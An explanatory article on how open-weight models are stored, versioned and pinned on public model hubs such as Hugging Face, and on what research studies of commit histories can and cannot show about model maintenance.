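# How open models are versioned, documented and maintained on public model hubs

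## How models are published and changed on a public hub

A model hub is a public website that stores the files of machine-learning models and lets anyone download them. Hugging Face runs the largest one. Companies, universities and hobbyists use it to publish open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learned in training, often billions of them) anyone can download and run on their own machine. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep the training data and code private.

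On a public hub, anyone can see a model's files, and the hub saves each change to them with a date, an author and an identifier. In principle, anyone can work out which files a user had on a given day, or whether a hospital installed the same model that a researcher had tested earlier. When a company offers a model only through its own servers, outsiders see only its answers, so they have no files to compare if the company replaces the model.

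Most of the tools for publishing and changing models on a hub come from ordinary software development. *Repositories*, part of Hugging Face's documentation, explains that the hub stores every model as a Git repository, which is a folder together with its history of changes. Git is the standard program for tracking changes to source code.

### What a repository contains

The repository of a mid-sized chat model holds perhaps a dozen files, and nearly all the bytes are weights. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up about 14 gigabytes. Developers usually split them over several files in the safetensors format and add a small index that maps each block of numbers to its file. New weights can change anything about a model, including its knowledge, its writing style and which requests it refuses. But a developer can also replace a weight file without changing the model at all, for instance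 by converting the same numbers from an older file format. Rounding the numbers to fewer bits falls somewhere in between. All three changes look alike in a list of changed files, because each replaces one very large file with another.

A configuration file, `config.json`, is stored alongside the weights. It contains the dimensions of the network (the number of layers, their width and the vocabulary size) and the settings that software needs to run it. A wrong dimension usually stops the model from loading, but mistakes in other settings can cause no error message. For example, many language models track the position of each word by rotating vectors through an angle, and the configuration sets how that angle scales for long inputs. With a different scaling factor, the same weights compute different results, and the damage may appear only in long documents. Another file, `generation_config.json`,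 holds defaults for producing text, such as how much randomness to allow and which symbol means "stop". If the stop symbol is wrong, the model keeps generating text after it has finished its answer, and sometimes writes the user's next question.

The tokenizer splits text into units called tokens and assigns each one an integer, and the network receives only these integers. For example, a tokenizer might split "unpinned" into "un", "pin" and "ned" and pass on 348, 9021 and 2817. In training, the model learned what tends to follow those numbers in that order. A tokenizer that splits the word differently, drops a leading space, or omits the marker that opened every training text gives the network a sequence that rarely or never appeared in training. Output quality then falls, even though the weights have not changed. The drop may be large, or it may affect only some languages or program code.

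A chat model also needs a chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into a single string of text for the model to continue. The template puts markers around each turn, lists any tools the model may use, and in some models inserts a default instruction at the top. A developer who deletes a default safety instruction from the template changes the model's behaviour for everyone who relied on it, even though the edit may be only a few dozen bytes in a 14-gigabyte folder.

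Some repositories also include Python code for model designs that the standard software libraries do not support. If the user permits it, this code runs on the user's machine, so an edit to the code can change the model's computations, and a malicious edit can compromise the machine.

Changing the licence or the model card does not directly change the model's output. A licence change alters what people may do with the model. Under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, whose copyright grant is irrevocable, someone who obtained a model before its developer switched to stricter terms keeps the old rights to that copy. The repository's dated history is good evidence of which terms applied when. The model card is the repository's README page. It starts with machine-readable fields (licence, language, the model it derives from), followed by prose about uses, training data, tests and limits.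 Cards vary greatly in quality. They can still affect results indirectly, because users copy their recommended settings and prompt wording.

### Commits, revisions, branches and tags

A commit is a saved set of changes. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for one of the company's own repositories lists each commit with its message, its author and a short code such as 986491d, which is the start of a 40-character identifier. Git computes the identifier from the contents of all the files, the previous commit's identifier, the author, the date and the message. Changing any of these changes the identifier, so a developer cannot edit an old commit and keep the same identifier.

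Developers can make commits with ordinary Git commands or with Hugging Face's own Python library. The company's guide *Create and manage a repository* accepts the use of Git but warns that machine learning differs from other software work. A full Git copy of a repository with many huge files can fill a disk. Developers can also make small edits on the website, and outsiders can propose changes, which the owner may merge. Accepted changes become commits regardless of how they were made.

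A revision is the exact state of the repository at one commit. Git lets developers refer to a revision by a branch or tag name instead of its 40-character commit hash. A branch is a line of work, and its name always refers to the newest commit on that line. The default branch on Hugging Face is `main`. A tag, such as v1.0, labels one particular commit and stays there when new commits arrive, but few model developers use tags.

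Technically the two are close relatives. The programming interface of Hugging Face describes both with the same record: a name, a full reference and a target commit. The permanence of a tag is largely a matter of good manners. HexDocs' *HuggingfaceClient.Hub.Tags*, the manual of an independent programming library for the hub, has one command to create a tag and another to delete it. An owner can therefore remove v1.0 and create a new v1.0 on a different commit. (Confusingly, the hub also uses "tag" for topic labels such as "text-generation", which sort search results and have nothing to do with versions.)

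Pinning a model means loading it by a fixed revision rather than by a name whose contents can change. In the common Python libraries, the user does this by passing the commit identifier as the `revision` argument. Without that argument, the library fetches the newest commit on `main`. The argument also accepts branch names, so `revision="main"` looks like a pin but has the same effect as omitting the argument. If a model relies on Python code from a second repository, the user has to pin that repository separately.

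A pin works only while its commit exists. HexDocs' *HfHub.Git*, the manual of another independent library, documents a command that squashes a repository's history into a single commit, and its example has the comment "destructive". After an owner runs the command, a pin to an old commit can stop working.

Git was designed for text, where it can show which lines changed, and it handles a 5-gigabyte block of numbers badly. The hub therefore stores large files outside Git and keeps a small pointer file in the repository. The pointer contains the real file's size and its SHA-256 hash, a 64-character fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Because the pointer is part of the commit, a new weight file changes the pointer and therefore the commit identifier. Two people can check whether they have the same weights by comparing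 hashes instead of whole files, but a matching hash does not show who trained the weights or whether they are any good.

The pointers refer to files in Xet, a storage system that Hugging Face built for files of up to terabyte scale. Xet cuts files into small chunks and stores each distinct chunk once, so keeping an old version takes little extra space if it shares most of its bytes with the new one. The company also sells Storage Buckets for files that change constantly. Buckets have no Git history, so a model distributed from one has no commit record.

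### One repository, three commits

Take an imaginary repository, `example-lab/heron-7b`, whose developer makes three commits in a spring:

- 3 March, commit 1f0c9ae, "Upload model". The first weights, with a faulty tokenizer that leaves out the marker at the start of each text.
- 10 March, commit 8b2e417, "Fix tokenizer". The same weights, with the marker restored.
- 2 June, commit c47ad05, "Update weights". Weights from a further round of training, under the same file names as before.

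Ana loads the model by name, while Ben pins it in his first week to the full identifier of revision 1f0c9ae. Neither edits their code after that.

| Day of loading | Ana (by name) | Ben (by revision) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | first weights, faulty tokenizer | first weights, faulty tokenizer |
| 12 March | first weights, corrected tokenizer | first weights, faulty tokenizer |
| 5 June | new weights, corrected tokenizer | first weights, faulty tokenizer |

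Ana has run three different systems from one unchanged script. If she published test scores on 12 March and a reader repeats her test in June, the reader tests weights that did not exist when she wrote, and nothing in her code shows this. Ben's results are repeatable but contain the same mistake every time, and he will never receive the tokenizer fix unless he looks for it. He probably wants 8b2e417, which combines the first weights with the corrected tokenizer. By June, Ana could also get that combination only by pinning it.

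Caching makes real cases more complicated. The library keeps downloaded files on the user's machine. If the machine is online, the library checks whether `main` has moved and downloads whatever changed. Otherwise, it uses the files it already has. Two colleagues who run Ana's script on the same June afternoon can therefore get different models if one of them is offline with an older cached copy.

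The developer of heron-7b had better options for the June update. They could have tagged the March state as v1.0 and the June state as v2.0, which would at least have given users readable names to load by. Or they could have put the new weights in a new repository, such as `heron-7b-v2`, so that the old name kept its old contents. The hub supports this second option with a metadata field called `new_version`. When a developer adds the field to the old model's card and sets it to the new repository's name, the old model's page links to the new one. If the newer model's card has the same field, the hub follows the chain and links to the latest model.

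The link helps only people who visit the page. Ana's script would keep loading the old repository without any warning. That is right for repeatable tests, but she may not want it if the new version fixes something serious. The field also connects separate repositories, so it doesn't help when a developer changes the weights in place, as in the June commit above.

### Base models and derived models

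Many repositories on the hub hold reworked versions of somebody else's model. The original is the base model, and a model made from it by further training, compression or merging is a derived model. Further training, usually on a small and specialised dataset, adjusts the weights towards a task or a style. Some makers instead train and publish only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which takes fewer computing resources but means that users need the base model as well. Compression, or quantisation, rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, for example by averaging them. The maker of a derived model can name its base model in the `base_model` metadata field.

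Developers have built more than 170,000 derived models on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's fall 2026 report.

Users often download a derived copy and never the original. In late October 2026, *Models*, Hugging Face's public list, showed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek's own repository of its V4.1 Flash model and 1.38 million for a compressed copy by the research group ISTA-DASLab. For flint, a text model with 40 billion weights, the original had 14,000 downloads and a compressed copy by Unsloth had 178,000. These figures somewhat overstate the copies' lead, because the hub counts every file separately in the format they use, so one person who downloads the whole folder can count several times. The pattern also does not always hold. Alibaba's own repository for Qwen3.8-27B had 7.5 million downloads, far more than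 the one derived version near it in the list. Each of these copies is a separate repository with its own commits and owner. Pinning the compressed copy therefore does not pin anything in DeepSeek's repository, and a correction that DeepSeek commits does not reach the copy's user until somebody makes the copy again.

### The size and ownership of the hub

In late October 2026, the same list from Hugging Face contained 3,192,960 models. theCUBE Research reports 2.43 million at the start of the year, so the list grew by an average of about 2,500 models a day. 凤凰网 reports about two million new repositories in the first ten months of the year, but that total must include datasets and small apps, which the hub also stores as repositories.

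Very few of these models are used much. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese financial news article from 华尔街见闻 that summarizes the hub's summer 2026 report, 1.5% of model repositories received 99.2% of downloads. The hub had 2.96 million repositories at the time, so that is about 44,000 models. Most downloads are of small models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%.

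The share of models that are rarely downloaded is less certain. The summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The spring report by Hugging Face (2026) put that share at about half and found that the top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads. The hub's growth cannot explain the difference. The spring report counted a little over two million models, and even if every model added since then had stayed below 200 downloads, the share would have risen to only about two thirds. The two reports probably count downloads differently. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, since a server that reloads a model every hour adds to the count each time.

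Both reports find that use is heavily concentrated in a small share of models. A percentage of all models on the hub therefore mostly describes uploads that hardly anyone uses, and it can differ widely from the same percentage for popular models, which describes what people run.

Alibaba's ModelScope plays a similar role in China to Hugging Face and also keeps models in Git repositories. Chinese developers often publish the same weights on both sites, where the two copies have separate histories that can diverge. Google's Kaggle automatically gives each upload of a model a version number. Ollama's library offers models packaged for personal computers under short names, and the contents behind a name can change there too. Research on how developers version and maintain open models draws overwhelmingly on Hugging Face, because its histories are public and easy to collect in bulk.

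Those histories are stored on the servers of one company, Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the hub would stay open to every model developer and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Huang also described Nvidia as the hub's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026).

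The sale has not closed, and is expected to close in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). In late October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). CNBC separately confirmed that an inquiry exists, but not what the department was asking (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*, 2026).

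## What a commit history records and what it leaves out

Unlike the commits in the heron-7b example, real commits rarely come with an explanation. Researchers studying how people maintain their models have to infer much of it from file changes, dates and short messages, often across hundreds of thousands of repositories. They can answer some questions exactly, such as when a tokenizer file last changed. It is much harder to tell whether anybody still looks after the model, because a repository can be quiet or busy for reasons unrelated to maintenance.

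### From repositories to a table of commits

The first step is to list the models, which a script can do through Hugging Face's programming interface (API). The API provides details of every public model, including its tags, size, likes, downloads and model card. *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch, 2024) describes collecting these details for more than 380,000 models by running many requests in parallel, with some care to stay within the hub's limits. This method can't access private repositories. *The AI Community Building the Future* (2024), another large study of activity on the hub, also covers only public repositories.

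The API supplied commit messages but not the list of files that each commit changed. Researchers need the Git history to get that list. They can copy the history without downloading the weights, since Git holds only pointers to them. A program such as PyDriller then reads each commit. For the June commit in heron-7b, it would return the date, the developer's name, the message "Update weights" and the names of the weight files.

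Configuration files are lists of named settings, so a script can compare the file before and after a commit and report which settings the developer added, removed or changed. Castaño and other colleagues did this in a follow-up study, *How do Machine Learning Models Change* (2026), which covers 680,000 commits from 100,000 models. Changes to weight files are harder to study, because a new hash in the pointer shows only that the file changed, and a researcher has to download both versions to find out how. In a 2024 draft of the follow-up, the team did this for the tagged releases of only 27 models, because of the storage and computing required, and only for older file formats such as `.bin` and `.ckpt`.

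The last step is to sort the commits by type. Software engineers have long divided changes into corrective (repairing a fault), adaptive (keeping up with a changed environment) and perfective (improving something that already works). "Fix tokenizer" is corrective, but "Update weights" could be any of the three. The 380,000 models had more than 2.5 million commits, too many to sort by hand, so researchers use a language model.

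The dates in the resulting table can be misleading. When a developer uses ordinary Git, the date comes from the clock of the machine that made the commit, and the developer can set the date to anything. The first commit may also predate a model's publication by months if the owner kept the repository private at first.

According to Castaño and colleagues, the hub does not preserve past download counts or a record of how a model's performance changed. Anyone who wants to track these figures over time has to save the current numbers regularly. Commit data alone therefore cannot show whether users abandoned a model after a bad update.

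### HFCommunity and the suitability of the hub

Collecting all this takes a lot of time. *HFCommunity* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2024) describes a shared database that combines API data, such as tags and discussions, with the commits and file changes from Git. Researchers can instead download a copy of this database and query it offline. For example, a short query that counts the files in each repository showed that 14.8% of repositories had only one. The project planned to release a new copy every month. According to its manual, by SOM Research, extracting all models takes about 54 hours on a server with eight processor cores and 64 GB of memory.

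Castaño's team also took its lists of changed files from HFCommunity, so a mistake in that database would affect both groups' findings.

In *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies* (2025), Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, who built the HFCommunity database, compared the hub with sites such as GitHub, the main public site for source code. They listed the features such sites offer, asked 24 developers and researchers to rate the list, and checked which features Hugging Face had. It lacked 15, including an issue tracker, code review and a formal way to publish releases. They also analysed the October 2023 copy of HFCommunity, which covered 636,072 repositories (381,240 models, the rest datasets and small apps), and discussed the results with five interviewees, one of whom worked on the hub.

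More than one in ten of the repositories (67,341) had nothing to study because their only file was `.gitattributes`, a settings file for Git. Among the 252,152 repositories that were at least six months old, about 86% had no more than one month of activity. Ait and colleagues suggest that people use the hub for hosting rather than development. Machine-learning teams usually keep their source code on GitHub and upload the finished model to Hugging Face. The API has no field that connects the two, so a researcher has to search the text of the model card for a GitHub link, and may find several.

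They conclude that the hub suits studies of discussions, social networks and links between repositories. For studies of development practice, they recommend combining it with GitHub, and they consider it still too young for research on long-term trends. This seems right, though a lack of recent commits is weak evidence of neglect, because a model that works and needs no changes also stops receiving them.

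Because so many repositories are empty or idle, a study's results can depend on which ones it samples. Castaño and colleagues propose grouping models by field, file size quartile and popularity quartile, then sampling at random from each group. The popularity quartiles may do little to separate widely used models from the rest. In the October 2023 data, the median repository had no downloads and three quarters had at most one, so the top quartile would include both models with a handful of users and models with millions. A separate group for the few thousand most downloaded models would help more.

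### When the history and the work differ

Hugging Face's training library has an option to upload the weights every time it saves them. If the developer of heron-7b had used this option and saved every 500 steps, a run of 40,000 steps would have left the repository with 80 commits instead of three. The commits would have accumulated over a few days without anyone doing more maintenance.

In *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023) found one repository with 97,237 commits, nearly 4% of all commits in their collection of 380,000 models. They also found that the median gap between commits was 27 minutes, while the mean was 52.6 days. Commits evidently come in bursts separated by long gaps, so either number alone is misleading about how often people update their models.

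Researchers can reduce the problem by counting the days or weeks in which a repository changed, or by giving each model equal weight regardless of how many commits it has. They can also drop commits with typical automatic messages, such as "Training in progress, step 500". This filter misses commits from scripts that use custom messages, and it can't distinguish people from scripts when both use the default message "Upload model".

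Automated commits also affect research on version numbers. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) compares 3,471 declared versions with about 524,000 changes, treating each change as a potential version. The larger figure is best read as an upper limit on the number of versions, because a checkpoint saved partway through training counts the same as a finished update.

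A commit history can also understate the work behind a model. A company may train a model for half a year, discard several attempts, test the result and then upload everything in one commit, leaving most of the work out of the public history. *How do Machine Learning Models Change* found that popular projects often started from a more mature state, with fewer early, foundational commits, which is some evidence that this is common among successful models. Ranking models by their number of commits would put many of these below models that took much less work.

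An owner can also shorten a repository's history. If the developer of heron-7b squashes its three commits into one, the tokenizer error and its correction disappear from the record, and the repository looks as if someone uploaded a finished model once and never changed it. Owners can have good reasons to do this, such as saving storage or removing a password committed by accident. Ait and colleagues also mention a tool on the hub that duplicates a repository without its Git history, so the copy's history starts on the day it was made, even if the model is three years old.

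In the Hugging Face forum thread *Why do the commit histories of Hugging Face's datasets and models appear recent*, a researcher asked about a history that had changed in the middle of a project. The researcher had looked at GEM, a text dataset, in October, and later found that its history started on 25 January. Someone replied that people often edit metadata and pointed to a commit that fixed a typo, which explains the recent entries but not why the older ones are missing. The researcher asked directly whether updates replace the history, and got no answer. The message on the typo commit suggests that Hugging Face was filling the repository from its separate `datasets` library, so a fresh copy may have overwritten the old history, but nobody in the thread confirmed this. GEM is a dataset, but models use the same kind of repository.

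Researchers can detect such changes by comparing the current history with an older snapshot. Altering a commit changes its identifier and the identifiers of all later commits. If the identifiers in an October snapshot have vanished from `main` by November, somebody has rewritten the history or moved the branch back to an earlier point. This method only works if the researcher saved the October snapshot before having a reason to check for changes.

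A model's commit history is also split when a new version gets a new repository. If the developer puts the June weights in `heron-7b-v2`, commits to the old repository stop and the new repository's history starts in June. A measure such as "months since the last change" would classify heron-7b as abandoned, even though its developer has just replaced it. To correct this, a researcher has to link the two repositories by name, owner or the `new_version` field. The error is probably largest for well-known developers, who often give each model generation its own repository.

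The API lists only repositories that exist on the day of collection, so a history gathered in November 2023 leaves out any model deleted before then. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. If owners mostly delete failed experiments, the remaining models look better maintained than the average upload, but if they delete old versions after releasing new ones, the data lack the models with the longest records. Comparing snapshots also helps here, although it misses any model uploaded and deleted between two collection dates.

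### How reliable are the commit labels?

In their 2023 study, Castaño and colleagues classified commits as corrective, adaptive or perfective using DistilBERT, a small language model they trained further for the task. The model's only input was the commit message, which often contained no information about the developer's purpose because many messages on the hub are defaults.

The follow-up used a finer scheme of 15 types, adapted from earlier research on machine-learning code. In June 2024 the team used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, to classify the commits. Gemini received each commit's title, message, list of changed files and changes to the configuration files, and could assign several types to one commit. The team left out the differences between README versions because they made the input much longer and added redundant text. The input therefore showed that a commit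 changed the model card, but not whether the change was a punctuation fix or the withdrawal of a safety claim.

Some of the labels are questionable, even among the examples in the 2024 draft. One commit added a setting called `clip_sample` to make an image model compatible with DDIM, a method for generating images with an already trained model, yet it appears under "Training Infrastructure". Another commit added a safetensors file and appears under "Output Data", though most people would call it uploading weights.

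These names affect how one reads the totals. "Training Infrastructure" was the most common type in the draft, with 73,438 of 235,128 commits. The team took its growth as a sign that developers were working harder to improve the training process, but commits from a script that uploads a checkpoint every few minutes would plausibly get the same label. The label was also more common when commits came close together and less common after gaps of more than a day, as one would expect from scripts. Both explanations may be partly true, and one cannot tell them apart from the label.

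To check Gemini's work, the team compared it with manual labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck. Two people who label commits at random will agree on some of them, especially if a few labels are very common. Kappa removes that part:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of commits on which the two sides agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each side uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The team drew random samples of 35 commits (the draft also mentions batches of 25), compared the labels and revised the prompt until kappa reached at least 0.9. Gemini then labelled the rest.

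Suppose that chance agreement is 25%. If the two sides agree on 33 of 35 commits, p_o is 0.943 and kappa is 0.92, which passes. With 32 of 35, kappa is 0.89, which fails. The test thus allows about two disagreements. (This assumes one label per commit. With several, the result also depends on how one counts partial matches.)

Gemini agreed with a human on 33 of 35 commits. Because that sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement runs from about 81% to 99%. At the lower end, Gemini would disagree with a human on almost one commit in five, or more than 40,000 in the draft's sample.

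Repeating the test until the prompt passes makes a lucky pass more likely. A prompt that agrees with humans 85% of the time has about a 9% chance of reaching 33 out of 35 on any one sample. Over five rounds with fresh samples, the chance of passing at least once rises to more than a third, even if none of the revisions improves anything. The revisions probably did improve the prompt, but the final score is still likely to be somewhat too high.

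A sample of 35 also provides almost no evidence about the labels for rare types. Gemini assigned "Pipeline Performance" to 425 commits in the draft, fewer than one in 500. About 94% of random samples of 35 would contain none of them, so the labels for this type could be mostly wrong without affecting kappa. The same is true of commits that add or remove a software dependency.

The team reasonably argues that samples of this size can be enough for a preliminary check. The check shows that Gemini could apply the scheme and that the common labels are mostly what a human would choose. The team also screened the full set for obvious errors and invented output, which catches nonsense better than plausible mistakes. A firmer test would use about 400 new commits, enough to estimate agreement of around 90% to within three percentage points, plus extra examples of the rare types. Even then, human and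 machine could agree on a wrong label, because neither has access to the developer's reason for writing "Update weights". Findings about which files changed are more trustworthy because they don't depend on these labels.

### How far the 2023 data carry over to 2026

The data in these studies is older than their publication dates suggest. *How do Machine Learning Models Change* was presented in a conference talk in April 2026, but the draft used data from 6 November 2023. The team explained in the draft that 380,000 models were already more than it needed and that collecting the data again would take too long. At most 12% of the models on the hub in late October 2026 could have been in the 2023 collection.

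Newer models also tend to use a different file format. In the 2023 data, 8% of model files were in the safetensors format and 65% had the older `.bin` ending, but safetensors is now the usual choice. A wave of commits that only converted weights from one format to the other would look like heavy updating, and would not recur once most developers had switched. Developers can also now keep training checkpoints in Hugging Face's Storage Buckets, which leaves fewer automatic commits in the history.

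Larger and more recent studies mostly cover other topics. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses metadata from 1.86 million models to reconstruct their family trees. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) compares the names of configuration settings in base and derived models, across 317,133 language models. Both show how models relate to one another much better than the 2023 data could, but neither follows individual repositories commit by commit.

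Repeating the commit studies today would take a lot of work. If the 54-hour extraction time in the HFCommunity manual dates from late 2023, the same extraction would now take about 19 days on the same server. As of September 2025, HFCommunity's code had last changed on 14 October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, but the monthly copies may have continued. Hugging Face now recommends that researchers start from ready-made community snapshots and use the API for current data.

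A commit history can still mislead in the same ways, because they follow from how Git and the hub work. Owners can still squash commits, and scripts can still make thousands of them. There are probably still a few busy repositories and a great many idle ones, since downloads in 2026 are just as concentrated. Exact percentages, such as the share of commits that change documentation, could have changed a lot in three years, so a figure from 2023 is at best a starting point for a new count.

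Other hubs need to be studied separately. The same methods would work on ModelScope, but its users may have different habits. Kaggle numbers versions automatically, so a version number there doesn't show that the developer chose to mark a release.

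## What commits show about maintenance

Maintenance is the work developers do on a product after its first release. In ordinary software, corrective, adaptive and perfective changes all touch particular lines of code, which another programmer can read to see what a change does. A file of weights has no such lines, so these three categories apply less clearly to changes in weights.

If a model gives the wrong year for a battle, its developer usually can't fix the error by editing one number in the weight file, because the model's knowledge is spread over many numbers. Developers usually train the model further instead, which changes much of the file at once and can make other answers worse. The faults that a developer can correct without such side effects, such as the missing marker in heron-7b's tokenizer, are mostly in the smaller files that accompany the weights.

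Adaptive work can mean keeping up with software changes, for example when a new version of a library expects a setting under a different name. The developer edits the configuration or converts the file format without changing the values of the weights. Adaptive work can also address concept drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the data it is used on diverges from the data it was trained on. Castaño and colleagues give this as a reason why models need regular maintenance. For example, a spam filter trained in 2023 was not trained on the scams of 2026, and editing its configuration won't help. Its developer has to train it again, and may publish the result as a new model in a new repository.

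Perfective work includes clarifying the model card, making the model faster and training it better. But further training often repairs some faults, adds newer data and improves quality together, so a single "Update weights" commit can be corrective, adaptive and perfective.

### Most models change very little

Castaño and colleagues found an average of 7.16 commits per model and a median of three in their November 2023 data on about 380,000 models. About 71% of models had fewer than five. The median commit changed two files, and the median model had one author. When someone creates a repository, the hub normally makes the first commit itself, adding only the settings file `.gitattributes`, so a model with three commits may have had only one upload and one edit to its card.

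Some well-known models had much longer commit histories. Among the 100 most popular models, the team counted 185 commits for OrangeMixs, a collection of image models, and 95 for ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese chat model. BLOOM, a multilingual language model built by a large research collaboration, had 108 commits by 22 authors. The team saw these as examples of real development work rather than automatic uploads.

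The team also sorted 2.76 million commits into the three traditional kinds. The classifier labelled 89.3% as perfective, 6.1% as adaptive, 2.5% as corrective, and most of the rest as combinations. The team concluded from this that model developers concentrate on gradual improvement, while developers of ordinary software spend more of their effort on bugs and new features.

The 2.5% figure is poor evidence that developers rarely fix faults. "Update tokenizer.json" counted as perfective, although a commit with that message could also repair a fault. "Add size details" counted as adaptive, although it adapts nothing. When the team checked 125 commits by hand, the classifier was right on 86% of them. If about 89% of commits really are perfective, a program that labeled every commit perfective would be right slightly more often.

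The team's account of how a model matures has a different problem. They divided each commit history into five stages and found that edits to the main weight file became less common over time, which they interpreted as a shift from development to stability. They also found a spike of edits to `.gitattributes` in the last stage, which is odd because the hub normally adds that file in the first commit. Repositories with only one commit may have been placed in the last stage, or the stages may have been in reverse order because the hub's programming interface lists the newest commits first. Either error could also distort the trend for weights.

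### Grading models by maintenance

Castaño and colleagues then graded every model as high or low maintenance. They used k-means, a method that sorts items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is close to its group's average. The method compared models on six measures, and the averages for the two groups were:

| Measure | High maintenance | Low maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 28.7 | 3.0 |
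| Commits per month | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Average days between commits | 8.0 | 61.2 |
| Longest gap in days | 170.7 | 255.9 |
| Authors | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Discussions closed | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The high group contained 62,818 models, or 16.4%, and the low group 319,477. The team asked for two groups, so the method would have produced a high and a low group even if nearly all models were well maintained, or nearly none. The 16.4% is therefore not an estimate of the share of models that are well maintained.

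Models in the high group averaged 11,390 downloads and 5.5 likes, compared with 241 and 0.25 in the low group. They were over four times as large and had model cards twice as long. Reinforcement-learning models, which learn by trial and error, often in simple games, made up 1.4% of the high group and 17.8% of the low group. Many of those in the low group are probably course exercises that nobody planned to maintain. Reported accuracy did not differ significantly (0.80 in the high group and 0.82 in the low group), but averages over such different tasks mean little.

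The team recommends the grade to users looking for actively maintained models that will probably be updated again. But the grade has serious weaknesses. Four of the six measures depend on the number and timing of commits, so a script that saves 80 checkpoints in a week can make a model look very well maintained. New models also have an advantage, because a model uploaded a week before the data collection can't have an eight-month gap. And a model without users has no discussions to close, so its low score on that measure may only reflect a lack of questions.

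Popularity may also cause commit activity rather than result from it. A widely used model attracts bug reports, proposed corrections and bots. Two of the most common commit authors in the data were bots, SFconvertbot and librarian-bot. SFconvertbot offers owners a copy of their weights in the safetensors format. Accepting the offer takes one click and adds a commit and a second author to the model's history.

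The team also suggests that the hub could add a long-term support label, which ordinary software projects use for versions they promise to keep stable and repair for a stated period. This seems more useful than the grade, because a user choosing a model for a hospital wants to know whether someone will fix it next year, and the label would show that the developer has promised to.

### Fifteen types of change

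The follow-up study, *How do Machine Learning Models Change*, used the narrower scheme of 15 types. The counts and examples below come from its 2024 draft, which sampled 50,000 models, and not from the revised version, which covers twice as many. Ten of the types, with a real commit for each, are:

| Type | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Project metadata | ChatGLM2-6B | "initial commit", adding `.gitattributes` |
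| Output data | Vicuna-13B, compressed | a new weight file |
| Model structure | Falcon-40B | settings for the number of layers and attention heads |
| Parameter tuning | basil_mix | a scaling factor for an image model |
| Input data | CLIP | tokenizer settings |
| Sharing | MPT-7B | a folder uploaded with Hugging Face's library |
| External documentation | Dolly-v2-12B | a citation in the model card |
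| Pipeline performance | ChatGLM2-6B, compressed | new code for calculating with compressed weights |
| Validation infrastructure | ChatGLM-6B, compressed | a check for code that fails to load |
| Add dependency | Camel-5B | a list of required software packages |

The other five are pre-processing, training infrastructure, internal documentation, and removing or updating a dependency.

The most common types of commit in the draft's data were training infrastructure (31% of commits), output data (31%) and project metadata (27%). A commit can have several types. The rarest were pipeline performance and adding or removing a dependency, each with fewer than 500 commits. The team read the small number of dependency changes as a sign of stability, but a simpler explanation is that most model repositories contain no list of software packages to change.

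Many of the 64,377 project metadata commits may be automatic. The team saw the large number as evidence of attention to documentation and data management, but their own example of a project metadata commit is the first commit, which the hub makes automatically. The sample has 50,000 models, so these first commits could account for up to 50,000 of the total. The timing is consistent with this, since 62.3% of project metadata commits came in the first phase of a model's history.

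The training infrastructure type probably also includes many automatic commits, in which a script uploads checkpoints during training. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (2025) uses a very similar list of 15 types and gives checkpointing as an example of this one. In the draft's data, commits of this type were also spread evenly over all phases of a model's history, as one would expect if a script saves the weights throughout training.

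None of this shows what share of the commits is automatic. Someone could measure it by counting the commits labelled training infrastructure that have default checkpoint messages, then reading a few hundred of the others with that label.

The boundaries between commit types also differ from study to study. In the 2025 study, one researcher labelled an update to `pytorch_model.bin`, the main weight file, as output data and another labelled it as model structure. They settled on model structure. In the 2024 draft, a new weight file counted as output data. Any difference between the two studies in the share of "model structure" commits would therefore partly reflect differences in labelling.

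A commit's type also doesn't show whether the change made the model better. *An Empirical Framework for Evaluating Semantic Preservation Using Hugging Face* (2025) describes a more direct approach, following a model's evaluation scores from one commit to the next. If the scores change after a commit that the developer described as a tidy-up, the commit did more than that. The researchers started from 1.7 million entries on the hub and ended with 536 models and more than 4,000 scores. Limits on the hub's API kept them from estimating how large a score change should count as a real change in behaviour. Their method could eventually separate harmless commits from important ones, but so far it covers about one entry in 3,000.

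### Which changes follow which

*How do Machine Learning Models Change* uses a Bayesian network to study the order of commits. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from A to B means that B's probabilities depend on the value of A. The variables here include the commit types, the size of the commit, the time since the previous commit and the model's popularity.

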